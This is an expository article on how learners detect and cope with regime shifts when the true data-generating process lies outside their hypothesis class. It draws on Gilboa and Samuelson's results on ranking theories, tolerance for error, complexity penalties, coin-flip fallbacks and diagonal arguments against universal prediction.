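# Detecting and adapting to regime shifts outside a learner's hypothesis class

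## What it means for the true process to lie outside a learner's hypotheses

A regime shift outside a learner's hypothesis class is a change in the process that produces the learner's data, after which none of the hypotheses the learner can use is true. The learner may be a person, a statistical procedure or a computer program. The problem arises in economics, where financial crises and abrupt changes of government policy alter how prices and output behave, in statistics, where analysts fit models they know to be simplifications, and in machine learning, where a trained system meets conditions that were absent from its training data. Much of the theory of learning assumes that one of the learner's hypotheses is true. Economists, statisticians, computer scientists and philosophers have each worked out part of what happens when none of them is, often under different names.

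### Predicting a sequence of 0s and 1s

*Subjectivity in Inductive Inference* (Gilboa and Samuelson, 2011) presents a small model that is enough to state most of the ideas. A learner watches a sequence of 0s and 1s. In each period the learner looks at the history so far, picks a theory, predicts the next symbol, and earns 1 if the prediction is right and 0 if it is wrong. The learner aims for a high average payoff in the long run.

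The data-generating process is a function d that assigns to every history h of 0s and 1s the probability d(h) that the next symbol is 1. It may be deterministic ("alternate 0 and 1") or random ("1 with probability 0.7, whatever came before"). A theory t has the same form, so every theory is a candidate for the true process. A learner using t predicts 1 when t(h) is above 0.5, predicts 0 when it is below, and flips a coin when it equals 0.5. If d(h) is 0.7 and the learner predicts 1, its expected payoff for that period is 0.7. Many theories usually fit the same history, so the learner also needs a ranking, called its preference over theories, to choose among them.

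Gilboa and Samuelson use weather to show how this differs from ordinary statistical learning. Forecasting one day's weather is a statistical-learning problem if days are assumed to be independent draws from a fixed distribution. Deciding whether global warming is under way is the kind of problem they have in mind. A rain forecaster can check frequencies against thousands of comparable days, but there is only one climate record, so nobody can check whether the trend would appear again in a second one. Regime shifts are like the climate problem because whether the rule has changed is a question about one whole history.

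### When the truth is on the list

The hypothesis class is the set of theories the learner can use. Suppose each symbol is independent of the others, and the class holds three theories, which set the probability of a 1 at 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. If the true probability is 0.7, the learning problem is realizable, or in game theorists' terms, the learner's beliefs contain a "grain of truth". Without the 0.7 theory, the class would be misspecified.

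With a misspecified class, the natural thing to ask is how bad the least bad theory is, and the answer depends on how one scores errors. One score is the payoff above. Another is log loss, which Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, defines as minus the logarithm of the probability that a predictor gave to what happened. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit: a theory that gave the observed symbol probability 0.5 loses 1 bit, one that gave it 0.1 loses 3.32 bits, and one that gave it 0 loses infinitely many. The KL divergence is the average extra log loss per observation from using a distribution Q when P is true:

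D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ [P(x)/Q(x)].

For a true probability of 0.7, the three theories score as follows.

| Probability given to a 1 | Average log loss (bits) | KL divergence from the truth (bits) | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 (true) | 0.881 | 0 | 0.7 |
| 0.5 | 1.000 | 0.119 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 1.103 | 0.222 | 0.7 |

The best theory in the class is the one with the smallest long-run loss on the true process. Once the 0.7 theory is gone, the best theory under log loss is 0.5. *Misspecified Universal Learning* (Vituri and Feder, 2026) describes the best theory as the projection of the truth onto the class, meaning the theory with the smallest KL divergence from the truth. The approximation gap is the loss of this best theory minus the loss of the true process. Here the gap is 0.119 bits per symbol, or 119 bits over a thousand symbols, and more data will not shrink it.

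Under the 0/1 payoff the ranking reverses. The 0.9 theory is badly overconfident, but it predicts 1 every time, exactly as the true theory would, and so it earns 0.7 and has a gap of zero. A false theory can therefore be as good as the truth for one purpose and poor for another. (Usage varies here. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, use "approximation error" for the whole loss of the best theory, including the part that no predictor could avoid, and note that other writers subtract that part, as the gap above does.)

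These definitions assume that a true process exists, but it may not. Clarke and Chanda (2025), in *Online Prediction for Streaming Observational Data*, restate statisticians' division of problems into three kinds. A problem is M-closed when one of the models under consideration is true. It is M-complete when a true model exists but is not among them, perhaps because it is too complicated to write down. Their example is protein synthesis, which has many interacting inputs. A problem is M-open when there is no true model that anyone could usefully identify, as when one tries to predict the next great novel from the world's literature. Clarke and Chanda concede that reasonable people may disagree about whether a given data set is M-complete or M-open. In an M-open problem, the approximation gap has no clear meaning because there is no true process to compare against. The learner's loss can still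 be compared with that of its own theories on the same data, and the difference, called regret, requires no assumption about where the data came from.

### Three kinds of shift

Take a learner whose theories are repeating blocks: "repeat 01 for ever", "repeat 001 for ever", and so on for every finite block. Now suppose the data run

01010101 001001001001…

The block has changed from 01 to 001. Both blocks are in the class, so this is a change of parameter within it. No single block generates the whole infinite sequence, but the theory "01 for eight symbols, then 001 forever" does. The learner can add this theory and every other theory of the form "pattern A until time n, then pattern B". There are 14 blocks of up to three symbols, so allowing one switch in the first hundred periods adds at most 14 × 13 × 100 = 18,200 theories, which is manageable. The learner then finds the date of the change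 as it finds any other unknown, by discarding theories inconsistent with the data.

A different case is

00001111 00001111 00001111…

If a sequence repeats the block 00001111, an observer who thinks in terms of "all 0s" and "all 1s" sees a new regime every four symbols, while a learner whose hypotheses include the repeating block sees one rule that never changes. The sequence switches between regimes that the learner's class already describes.

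Economists usually treat such switches as random. Hamilton (2005), in *Regime-Switching Models*, starts from a series whose average level jumps at some date. Using one equation before the jump and another after it would treat the jump as something anyone could have foreseen with certainty, so he concludes that there must be "some larger model encompassing them both". In the simplest such model, a hidden regime changes with a fixed probability in each period. The learner tracks the probability of each regime. At each step it adjusts these probabilities for a possible switch, multiplies each by the likelihood of the new observation under that regime, and rescales them to sum to one.

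Suppose that a 1 has probability 0.2 in the low regime and 0.8 in the high one, that either regime persists with probability 0.9 per step, and that the learner currently gives the high regime a 10% chance. Three 1s in a row raise that to 47%, then 78%, then 91%. The learner has followed a regime shift while keeping its original theory. This is ordinary learning, but it can still be hard. Hamilton notes that a data set often contains few transitions, which makes it hard to estimate what drives them, and that most applications allow only two or three regimes.

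A shift outside the class looks like this, with spaces added to show the pattern:

01010101 1 01 001 0001 00001…

After the eighth symbol, the gap between one 1 and the next grows by one place each time. No repeating block generates this pattern, and neither does any theory with a finite number of switches between blocks. The new rule is simple, so a process can lie outside a class without being complicated. Whether it lies outside also depends on the class. If the learner had the theory "lengthen the gap by one each time" and the option of switching to it, it could learn the same data in the ordinary way.

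Gilboa and Samuelson write that learning is "a hopeless task" when the process lies outside the set the learner considers possible. That seems right if learning means settling on the true rule, but too strong if it means earning a good payoff. In the growing-gap sequence, only twenty of the first 210 symbols after the shift are 1s. A learner who always predicts 0 has a false theory but is correct on the other 190 symbols, and the theory's success rate keeps rising towards 1.

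But the damage can also be severe. Suppose the learner with the low and high regimes keeps its probabilities fixed while the data change to strict alternation, 010101…. Each 1 makes the high regime look more likely, so the learner predicts another 1, and a 0 arrives. The 0 then makes the low regime look more likely, so it predicts another 0, and a 1 arrives. After the first few symbols it is wrong every time, so its payoff is 0. A coin flip would earn 0.5, and a one-line theory would predict the sequence perfectly.

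### Why a richer class does not remove the problem

Even if the class is enlarged to include every theory that a computer program could express, almost all possible processes lie outside it. A program is a finite text, and all finite texts can be listed by length, then alphabetically. The theories in the class are therefore countable, meaning that they fit on a single numbered list. Infinite sequences of 0s and 1s, each of which is a possible deterministic process, do not fit on such a list. Given any numbered list of them, flipping the first symbol of sequence 1, the second symbol of sequence 2, and so on produces a sequence that differs from every sequence on the list in at least one place.

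Sterkenburg regards the claim that the world produces only computable sequences as a substantive assumption that is hard to evaluate. He cites the statistician Mark Schervish's remark that, as far as he knew, nature is not "hampered by the same computability restrictions as statisticians". Gilboa and Samuelson likewise treat computability as a limit on the learner that need not apply to the data-generating process.

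Even a learner whose hypotheses include every computable theory has no computable way of using them that works on every computable sequence. *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* gives a short construction that shows why. For any program that predicts, a second program can run it on the history so far and output whichever symbol it did not predict. The second program is computable and only slightly longer than the first, and the first does no better than chance at predicting its output.

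A world that refutes each prediction is more plausible when it contains other learners. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) describes two players, Alice and Bob, each of whom assumes that the other's strategy belongs to some class. A strategy that learns to do well against everything in the class may itself fall outside it. In that case, if Alice's strategy is in the class, Bob's is not, and at least one of them faces a misspecified problem. The paper adds that realizability also fails when the environment contains agents as powerful as the learner. *Embedded Agency* (2019) reaches a similar conclusion from size alone, because a learner that is part of its world would have to contain a complete model of itself to hold an exact model of that world.

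### Detecting a shift, adapting to it, and limiting the damage

A learner can respond to a shift in three ways, and can do any of them without the others. Detecting a shift means concluding that the rule has changed or that the current theories no longer fit. Adapting means predicting well under the new rule. Limiting the damage means keeping losses tolerable under whatever rule applies, whether or not the learner knows that anything has changed.

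The learner facing the alternating sequence can easily detect that its model is wrong, because the model implies that it should be right about 59% of the time and it is right 0% of the time. But the earlier learner, left with the theories 0.5 and 0.9 when the truth is 0.7, can't detect its error from its loss alone if it uses the 0.5 theory. Its log loss is then exactly 1 bit on every symbol, whatever the data, just as the theory implies. A count of the 1s would soon reveal the error.

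For some problems, no statistic can reliably detect that the true process lies outside the learner's hypotheses. *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (2019) considers a learner whose only theory predicts ½ for every input. In one world, each label is a fresh coin flip, and the theory is as good as any predictor can be. In another, a hidden table fixes each input's label at 0 or 1, and the theory is badly wrong. If there are enough possible inputs, almost none appears twice in the data, so no procedure can tell the two worlds apart much better than by guessing.

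Forecasting methods often adapt to a change without detecting it. *SynForecast* (2026) reports an experiment on panels of 300 artificial monthly series, each 144 observations long, with and without a single jump in level. One method, a neural network called NHITS, uses only the last 18 observations. Jumps before that window hardly affected it, even though it has no mechanism for detecting them, because the data from the old regime had dropped out of the window. Jumps inside the window made its forecasts much worse. AutoETS, which fits the whole history, lost a little accuracy after any jump six or more observations back, and handled a jump exactly six back far better than the other methods did. These shifts are mild, since the series keeps its old pattern at a new level. Forgetting old data would not help the learner facing 010101…, because its class lacks the theory it needs. It would have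 to acquire a new theory, or at least be able to adjust the probability that a regime persists, which is currently fixed.

The simplest way to limit damage is to flip a fair coin for every prediction. This scores 0.5 on average against any process, even one built to refute the learner, but it gives up everything the learner could have gained by being right. A less drastic approach is to keep a fallback for when the learner's models fail. *Bayesian Predictive Decision Synthesis* (2022), a paper on combining forecasts, adds a "safe-haven" forecast to the candidate models, a deliberately spread-out distribution that puts more probability on outcomes the other models consider unlikely. When all the candidates predict badly, weight moves to this fallback, which caps the losses. The weight is also a crude detector, because a high value means that the candidate models are failing together, though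 it doesn't indicate what theory should replace them.

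## Why a learner needs a preference among theories that fit the data

A learner whose class contains the true process still has to pick it out, and data alone are not enough for that. Gilboa and Samuelson illustrate the difficulty with a question from intelligence tests: what comes after 1, 2, 4, 8? One theory is f(n) = 2ⁿ⁻¹, which continues with 16. Another is

g(n) = −(1/3)n⁴ + (7/2)n³ − (73/6)n² + 18n − 8,

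which gives 1, 2, 4 and 8 in the first four places and then 7. There is nothing special about 7. The lowest-degree polynomial through the four numbers has 15 as its next value. Adding c(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4) to it leaves the first four values alone and changes the fifth by 24c. A suitable c therefore gives any continuation at all, and c = −1/3 gives g.

Gilboa and Samuelson call a criterion for ranking theories objective if it depends only on the probabilities that the theories gave to past observations. Both f and g gave probability 1 to everything that happened, so no objective criterion ranks one above the other. A criterion is subjective if it does not depend on the data. The judgement that f is simpler than g is subjective in this sense, even if everyone shares it, because no observation would change it. Familiarity, elegance and prior probability are also subjective criteria.

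*Preferring Simplicity* (Gilboa and Samuelson, 2009), an earlier version of the paper, argues that judging the examiner takes the same preference for simplicity as judging the numbers, because the fact that past examiners liked simple answers is only more data. On this argument, a learner needs the preference even if the person who answers 7 has misjudged the examiner and not the numbers. People seem to share such preferences. Kendall and Oprea (2024), in *On the complexity of forming mental models*, showed subjects data from simple processes and asked them to predict later outputs. Many failed, and those who succeeded often could not describe the model they had used. But when several models fitted the data, subjects tended to favor the same simple ones.

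### Ranking by fit alone

Gilboa and Samuelson begin with processes that involve no randomness. They assume that the class of theories is countable, contains the true process, and has, for every finite history, at least one theory that fits. The learner whose theories are repeating blocks has a class like this, because the blocks can be put in a numbered list and repeating the whole history as one block always fits that history.

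A deterministic theory gives the history a probability of 1 until its first error and 0 from then on. Ranking by fit therefore only separates the theories that the data have refuted from those that have survived. Proposition 1 says that a learner who ranks theories this way, and uses no other criterion, earns a long-run payoff of 1/2. The proof is short:

1. After any history, some surviving theory predicts 0 next and another predicts 1, because the class contains a theory that fits the history followed by 0 and one that fits the history followed by 1.
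2. All the survivors fit equally well, so the learner picks one at random, and is as likely to pick a theory that predicts 0 as one that predicts 1.
3. Whatever the true process produces next, the learner is right with probability 1/2. This holds in every period, so the average is 1/2.

*Preferring Simplicity* gives the example of a commuter who records whether a bus runs in successive 12-hour periods and gets 0 1 0 1 0 1. The theory that the bus runs every second period fits this record, but so do the binary digits of 43/128, which imply one more bus and then none. Two other fractions also fit: 42/128, whose digits imply that the bus will never run again, and 87/256, whose digits imply that it will run in each of the next two periods.

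The even split in step 2 applies only when the learner has no criteria left for choosing among theories. An uneven split could beat 1/2 on some processes, but only by doing worse on others. Gilboa and Samuelson agree that after a thousand 0s the learner ought to expect another 0, but they count that expectation as part of the learner's preference over theories. On this reading, Proposition 1 is close to true by definition. It is interesting because the learner predicts no better than someone without memory or computing power, despite having unlimited amounts of both.

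Rewarding theories for past success is not enough either. *Dynamics of Inductive Inference in a Unified Framework* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2011) models a learner who spreads weight over conjectures. Each conjecture is a set of possible histories, such as all those in which the oil price rises whenever demand does. The paper shows that giving more weight to conjectures that did well, or that would have minimized regret, does not lead to effective predictions unless the learner knows something more about the problem.

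### Adding an order

Now give the learner a ranking that it fixes before any data arrive, and let it use the highest-ranked theory among the survivors. Gilboa and Samuelson call a ranking discriminating if, for every theory, only finitely many others stand ahead of it or level with it. Numbering the theories 1, 2, 3 and so on produces such a ranking. Proposition 2 says that a learner with any discriminating ranking earns 1, whichever process in the class is true:

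1. Only finitely many theories stand ahead of the true one or level with it.
2. Each of them either makes the same predictions as the true theory for ever, or makes an error at some date, which refutes it permanently.
3. After the last of these dates, the learner's top theory is the true one or makes the same predictions.
4. From then on the learner makes no mistakes, and the earlier ones vanish from the long-run average.

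If no theories tie and the true theory ranks Nth, the learner makes at most N − 1 mistakes, because each mistake refutes the theory in use. Suppose the block learner ranks its theories by length and then alphabetically: 0, 1, 00, 01, 10, 11, 000, 001 and so on. If the data are 001001…, the true theory ranks eighth, so the learner can make at most seven mistakes. It makes only one, on the third symbol, because by then the data have refuted all seven theories ahead of the true one.

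The basis for the ranking hardly matters in the long run, because a learner that ranks the true theory billionth still earns 1 eventually. It matters a great deal when the learner has limited time, and the proposition does not help us choose a basis.

The finiteness condition rules out two kinds of failure. A learner might rank all theories that begin with a 0 equally, above every other theory. If the data begin with a 0, infinitely many of these theories will still fit after every later observation, and they will disagree about what comes next. Since they are tied in the ranking, the learner must again guess at random, and it earns 1/2.

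A ranking without ties can do even worse. Suppose the learner prefers theories that predict 1 in the first period, then among those the ones that predict 1 in the second, and so on. If the data are always 0, the highest-ranked theory that fits the data so far always predicts that the next symbol will be 1, so the learner is wrong every time and earns 0. The learner never adopts the true theory, "all 0s", because infinitely many theories that fit the data so far always rank above it.

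Another natural idea is inertia, or keeping a theory until the data refute it. Gilboa and Samuelson test this on processes that produce only 0s from some date on, like the supply of a resource that will run out. The data are all 0s, but whenever the learner needs a new theory, it never picks "all 0s". It picks one of the form "k more 0s, then a single 1, then 0s for ever", with probability 1/2 for k = 0, 1/4 for k = 1, 1/8 for k = 2 and so on. Each theory makes k correct predictions and then a wrong one. The average value of k is 1, so the learner is wrong half the time.

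Inertia does suffice if every theory has a fixed positive weight and the learner picks among the surviving theories in proportion to their weights (Proposition 3). If the true theory has 1% of the total weight, the chance of missing it in n picks is at most 0.99ⁿ, and once the learner picks it, inertia keeps the learner from dropping it. But the weights matter more than the inertia. Even a learner who picked afresh every period would succeed, because the combined weight of the surviving theories that will later fail shrinks towards zero.

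Such weights amount to a Bayesian prior. Any prior that gives every theory in a countable class a positive probability is also a discriminating ranking. At most 100 theories can have a probability of 0.01 or more, at most 1,000 can have 0.001 or more, and so on. A Bayesian would average all the theories' predictions instead of using only the most probable theory, but either method earns 1 in the limit.

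### Noise, tolerance and stability

So far the ranking has cost nothing, because the learner applied it only to theories that fitted perfectly. With random data, the learner has to decide how much fit to give up for a theory it ranks higher. Gilboa and Samuelson introduce an error rate ε, between 0 and 1/2. After every history, the true process and all the theories give the next symbol a probability of either ε or 1 − ε of being 1. A theory is right in a period if the symbol it considered more likely appears. Someone who knew the true process would be right a fraction 1 − ε of the time. The average log-likelihood of a theory that has been right a fraction p of the time is

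θ(p) = p log(1 − ε) + (1 − p) log ε,

so requiring a minimum fit is the same as requiring a minimum success rate, γ.

If ε = 0.1, the true theory has a 0.9¹⁰⁰ chance, or about 1 in 38,000, of being right in all of the first 100 periods. But the class always contains some theory that has been right every time by luck. A learner who insists on the best fit will therefore discard the true theory, adopt a lucky one, discard that when it makes an error, and repeat this forever. The same happens in the long run with any γ above 1 − ε.

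Proposition 5 says the payoff from this is 1/2, but it assumes that the learner's favourite lucky theories always include some that predict 0 and some that predict 1. Gilboa and Samuelson admit that this assumption is not obviously true, and it can fail. Suppose that 1s appear 90% of the time and that every theory has the form "always 1, except in these periods", followed by a finite list of period numbers. If the learner prefers theories whose listed numbers have a smaller sum, then its favourite among the theories that fit perfectly lists only the periods in which a 0 has appeared, so it predicts 1 next. The learner changes its theory after every 0, but its payoff is still 0.9.

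It is more dependable to set γ slightly below 1 − ε, for example at 0.8. The true theory's success rate tends to 0.9, so from some date on it always passes the test, and the learner uses the highest-ranked theory that passes. The ranking is still necessary because without it the learner chooses at random among a great many passing theories and earns 1/2 (Proposition 4).

A ranking and some tolerance for error are still not enough, as a contrived example shows. The true process produces a 1 with probability 0.9, and ten special theories are at the top of the ranking. In each period, the highest-ranked of the ten with a success rate of at least 0.8 predicts 0, and the others predict 1. The learner uses the theory that predicts 0, so it is right only 10% of the time. When that theory's success rate drops below 0.8, another of the ten takes over, and the old one recovers by predicting 1. The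 learner never runs out of bad theories, because the average success rate of the ten is about (9 × 0.9 + 0.1)/10 = 0.82, so at least one is always above 0.8. The learner's payoff falls to ε, here 0.1, while a coin flip would give 0.5.

This happens because the learner looks only at each theory's current success rate. Gilboa and Samuelson's remedy is to count the periods, from some starting date, in which a theory's success rate was at least γ. The learner uses the theory with the highest count and breaks ties by rank. A theory that keeps dipping below γ falls further behind one that stays above it. Since only finitely many theories outrank the true one, the learner eventually settles on a theory that stays above γ, and using it forever gives a payoff of at least γ. A later starting date makes it less likely that early bad luck lowers the true theory's count. By Proposition 6, the payoff approaches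 1 − ε as γ rises towards 1 − ε and the starting date moves later. The learner still needs the ranking, because for any history, some theory constructed in hindsight would have been right in every period and so has a perfect count.

### Switching as a signal

Proposition 7 shows that the learner can set γ just below 1 − ε without knowing ε, by learning the right value from its own behaviour. In each period, the learner considers a grid of values for γ and works out which theories it would have favoured under each value over the second half of the history. If γ is above 1 − ε, no theory keeps up the required success rate, so the learner would have kept switching. If γ is below 1 − ε, the true theory eventually meets that rate throughout the second half. Constant switching is therefore a sign that γ demands a better fit than the noise allows. The learner adopts the largest γ at which some theory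 stayed among the best throughout, and predicts with the highest-ranked theory that did. As data accumulate, γ and the average payoff both converge to 1 − ε, whatever ε is. Gilboa and Samuelson do not claim that the procedure is efficient, and it relies on an oracle, a hypothetical device that finds the best theories at each step.

The learner can interpret its switching this way only because the true process is in its class. If it were not, the learner might also switch endlessly, because every theory it tried would eventually fail. It could then lower γ until some false theory passed consistently, but it would then treat any pattern that theory missed as noise.

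### Penalties for complexity

Statisticians usually trade fit against simplicity gradually instead of setting a threshold. The Akaike information criterion subtracts a penalty for each parameter from a theory's log-likelihood, and minimum-description-length methods subtract the length of the theory's shortest description. Gilboa and Samuelson study a general version, average log-likelihood minus αC(t), where C(t) is the complexity of theory t and α is the weight on complexity. They use the average because total log-likelihood keeps falling as data accumulate, so a fixed penalty would stop mattering. According to Proposition 8, the payoff tends to 1 − ε as α approaches 0, provided that the theories' success rates converge. This condition excludes the ten perverse theories.

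But α must not reach 0, because then only fit counts and the payoff drops to 1/2. The learner also can't know in advance how small α needs to be. With ε = 0.1, a theory that is right 90% of the time beats one that is right half the time by 1.27 bits per symbol. If the better theory has complexity 20 and the worse one has complexity 1, any α above 1.27/19, or about 0.067, keeps the learner on the worse theory forever.

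Dubova, Ross and colleagues (2025) question the traditional preference for simple models, given the success of very complex ones in predicting protein structures and forecasting climate, and the surprising benefits of using more parameters than data points. These findings suggest that the number of parameters can be a poor guide to which theories a learner should prefer. They are not evidence against Gilboa and Samuelson, whose ranking need not measure simplicity. A model with more parameters than data points can usually fit the data in many ways, so the fitting method still has to favour some of these fits over others.

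A preference for simple models can also emerge from fitting itself. Samuelson and Steiner (2024), in *Constrained data-fitters*, study a learner that tries to maximize likelihood but has limited ability to evaluate it. Under certain limits, simple models give the best fit the learner can achieve, because it cannot accurately assess the fit of more complex ones. A later version, *Robust latent data representations*, considers a learner that explains data by hidden types, such as consumers with different preferences, and estimates what the types are and how common each is. This is equivalent to dividing the sample into groups, each best explained by one type, to minimize the average misfit. The best solutions use a limited number of types, and small changes in the data leave the definitions of the types unchanged. Such a learner would probably interpret a small regime shift as a change in how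 common the familiar types are.

Theories that disagree about how many types there are may also fit the data equally well. In *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (2026), an employer's model allows for more types of worker than exist. Several theories then fit equally well, since the extra types might be absent or might be copies of real ones. The paper works out which theory a Bayesian employer comes to believe. In one example, she learns the true number of types if workers' types can differ in three or more outcomes, but not if they can differ in fewer. Proposition 2 has no bearing on this choice, because theories that always make the same predictions earn the same payoff.

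### When the assumptions fail

The proofs require a countable class, but most statistical models have continuous parameters and so contain uncountably many theories. Gilboa and Samuelson defend the assumption by appealing to Church's thesis, which implies that a computer program could make any prediction a learner can make. There are only countably many programs, so a learner can use only countably many theories. The true process may not be among them. If it is not, the proof of Proposition 2 fails at the first step, the data eventually refute every theory in the class, and there may be no limit to the number of mistakes the learner makes.

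The model also assumes that a single rule generates the whole history. That rule can include a regime shift, as in "repeat 01 for eight symbols, then repeat 001 forever", but the learner needs to have it in its hypothesis class. If the rule is missing, a preference for stability can lead to large errors.

Suppose a learner has only two theories, "always 1" and "alternate", with an error rate of 0.1 and γ = 0.8. The data follow "always 1" for 1,000 periods and then alternate. Each theory is right 90% of the time in its own regime and 50% of the time in the other. After the shift, the overall success rate of "always 1" takes about 333 periods to fall below 0.8. The overall rate of "alternate" takes about 3,000 periods to reach 0.8, because it was right only half the time before the shift. It then needs about 1,333 more periods to match the number that "always 1" spent at or above 0.8. For more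 than 4,000 periods, the learner is right only half the time, although its class contains a theory that is right 90% of the time. If the class also contained "1s for 1,000 periods, then alternate", the learner would switch to that theory within about 333 periods of the shift.

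## What a learner can be guaranteed when no theory of its own is true

For most of their paper, Gilboa and Samuelson assume that every process that can occur is also a theory the learner can use. They justify this by saying that learning is hopeless outside the learner's hypothesis class. Towards the end, they drop the assumption and ask what the learner can still be guaranteed.

Without some precaution, it can't count on anything. Take the learner whose theories are repeating blocks, ranked by length, and give it the growing-gap sequence again:

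01010101 1 01 001 0001 00001…

After the shift, the only blocks that fit the whole history are nearly as long as the history itself. The learner therefore treats the latest symbols as the start of a repeat, and because the history began with 0101, it predicts a 1 after every 0. In each gap, it predicts the first 0 correctly and then predicts 1 until a 1 arrives, so it makes two correct predictions however long the gap is. The learner is right on 38 of the first 210 symbols after the shift, and its success rate keeps falling towards 0.

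### A coin flip as a safety net

Gilboa and Samuelson's remedy is for the learner to flip a coin whenever its theories do badly. The theories and their ranking are the same as in Proposition 2. The data-generating process is still deterministic, but it can be any function of the history. It may be a function that no program can compute, and it may always produce the symbol that the learner's current theory rules out.

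After n periods, the learner compares the fraction of its predictions that were right with a threshold of 0.5 − ε/log n. Here ε is a small positive number that the learner chooses, no longer an error rate. If the fraction is at or above the threshold, the learner uses the highest-ranked theory that fits the data. If it is below, the learner flips a fair coin for each prediction until the fraction recovers. According to Proposition 9, this learner earns at least 1/2 in the long run whatever the process, and earns 1 if the process is in its class.

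To see why the learner scores at least 1/2, we can define its lead as its number of correct predictions minus n/2, the number expected from flipping a coin.

1. The learner uses a theory only while its lead is at least −εn/log n. An error lowers the lead by 1/2, so using theories can never take the lead more than 1/2 below this line.
2. A coin flip is right with probability 1/2 whatever the process does, because the process depends only on the history of symbols and not on the coin. Bad luck can lower the lead further, but after n periods the effect of luck is only of the order of √n.
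3. Dividing by n gives the shortfall in the average payoff. Both ε/log n and 1/√n tend to zero, so the shortfall does too.

If the true process is in the class, then, as in the proof of Proposition 2, the highest-ranked surviving theory is always right after some date, whether or not the learner is using its theories. A learner that is flipping coins at that date will eventually go back to its theories, because a coin's success rate approaches 0.5 faster than the threshold does. After 10,000 flips, a coin's success rate is typically within about 0.005 of 0.5, while the threshold with ε = 0.1 (using natural logarithms) is 0.489. After a million flips, the typical deviation is 0.0005 and the threshold is 0.493. Once the learner is using its theories again, all its predictions are right, so its success rate rises and it never goes back to the coin.

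This explains the odd form of the threshold. A fixed threshold of 0.49 would guarantee a payoff of only 0.49, so the allowance below 0.5 has to shrink to zero. It also has to shrink more slowly than 1/√n, or the learner could spend very long periods flipping coins after ordinary bad luck.

On the growing-gap sequence with ε = 0.1, the learner's success rate first falls below the threshold 35 symbols after the shift. From then on it mostly flips coins, and its payoff tends to 1/2 instead of 0. The theory "always 0" is in the learner's class and would have a payoff of almost 1, but the learner can't use it because the first 1 in the data refuted it. Online-learning methods, which compare a learner with the best theory in its class even if that theory has made errors, can guarantee more.

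### What the alarm can miss

The threshold works as an alarm, and this learner has no obvious alternative. Every finite history fits some theory in the class, so the data never refute the whole class. The learner also cannot conclude anything from the number of theories it has discarded, because the next one might be true even after a million mistakes.

A low payoff shows that the learner's predictions have been bad, not that the truth is outside its class. The alarm can go off when the true theory is in the class but ranks low, and it can fail to go off after a shift outside the class. For example, if a learner's success rate drops from 95% to 60%, it loses most of its advantage over a coin flip, but its average payoff falls only towards 0.6 and never reaches the threshold that would set off the alarm.

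Even when the alarm does go off, it can be very late. Gilboa and Samuelson do not calculate the delay, but it follows from their formula. Suppose a learner with ε = 0.1 makes 10,000 correct predictions, and then a shift makes every prediction wrong. After k errors its success rate is 10,000/(10,000 + k), and the alarm goes off when

10,000/(10,000 + k) < 0.5 − 0.1/log(10,000 + k).

This first happens at k = 10,412. A smaller ε would hardly help, since the learner needs more than 10,000 errors just to bring its average below 0.5. The delay also grows with past success, so after a million correct predictions the alarm would take about 1,028,000 errors.

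A partial failure takes longer to detect than a total one. If the success rate falls from 95% to 40% after 10,000 periods, the alarm takes about 50,500 more periods to sound, and the learner does worse than a coin flip throughout that time.

None of this contradicts Proposition 9, because a finite run of errors has no effect on a long-run average. But the proposition does not protect an investor who would be bankrupt after 1,000 errors. An alarm based on recent performance would respond much sooner, and statisticians have developed several.

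The learner handles the time after the alarm better. If its theories keep failing, it still returns to them occasionally, when lucky flips and the passage of time bring its success rate back to the threshold. In the example with 10,412 errors, it would at first use a theory in about one period out of 55, and less often later. This lets it check, with few extra errors, whether the theories have started to work again.

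### Why no computable learner can be guaranteed more than 1/2

Proposition 10 shows that no learner that a computer program could implement can guarantee a payoff above 1/2, because for every such learner some computable process holds its payoff to 1/2 or less. The proof uses the program described earlier, which simulates the learner and outputs whichever symbol the learner does not predict. When the learner predicts by flipping a fair coin, the program can output either symbol, and the learner is right half the time.

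This is a diagonal argument, like the one that flips the nth symbol of the nth sequence on a list. Suppose a learner predicts whichever symbol has been more common so far, and 0 when there is a tie. It first predicts 0, so the process produces a 1. Now 1 is more common, so the learner predicts 1 and the process produces a 0. The counts are tied again, so the cycle repeats. The resulting sequence, 101010…, makes every prediction wrong.

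Randomising helps because the process can depend on the learner's program but not on its random draws. Suppose the learner predicts 1 with probability q. A process that depends on q can produce the less likely symbol, so the learner is right with probability q or 1 − q, whichever is smaller. This probability is 0 if the learner never randomises, 0.3 if q = 0.7, and reaches its maximum of 0.5 only when q = 0.5. *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* extends the diagonal argument to randomising learners with a program that estimates the learner's probabilities by simulation and outputs the symbol the learner is less likely to predict.

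This guarantee requires the coin to be unpredictable. Many computers generate "random" numbers with a deterministic program and a starting value, called a seed. A process that could reproduce both could compute every flip in advance and make every prediction wrong. An opponent who sees each prediction before acting could do the same. The guarantee also gets weaker as the number of possible outcomes grows. For example, random guessing among ten outcomes is right only a tenth of the time.

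Proposition 10 is consistent with the earlier result that a learner earns 1 on every process in its class, because a learner whose class contained every computable process would not be computable. If it were, the process that refutes it would be in its class, and the two results would conflict. A program that looks like a theory may run forever on some histories without giving an answer, and no general procedure can identify all the programs that do this. A learner that picks one of them may wait forever for its prediction, and Gilboa and Samuelson then set its payoff at 0. They ignore this difficulty in their earlier results because they put no limits there on the learner's computing power.

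### Putnam's argument against a universal learning machine

The philosopher Hilary Putnam used the same kind of argument in *'Degree of confirmation' and inductive logic* (1979), which first appeared in 1963. He was arguing against Rudolf Carnap, who was trying to define a formula for how strongly any body of evidence supports a prediction. Putnam thought that such a formula should be computable and should eventually detect any computable pattern, meaning that the probability it gives to the correct next observation rises above 0.5 and stays there. But if a program can compute the probabilities, another program can use them to choose each observation so that its probability is never above 0.5, which produces a computable pattern that the formula never detects.

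Putnam believed that scientists could avoid the problem by putting hypotheses in a queue as people propose them, and always using the first one in the queue that agrees with all the data so far. If anyone proposes the true hypothesis, the scientist will eventually adopt it and keep it. Gilboa and Samuelson's learner follows the same rule, except that its ranking is complete before any data arrive.

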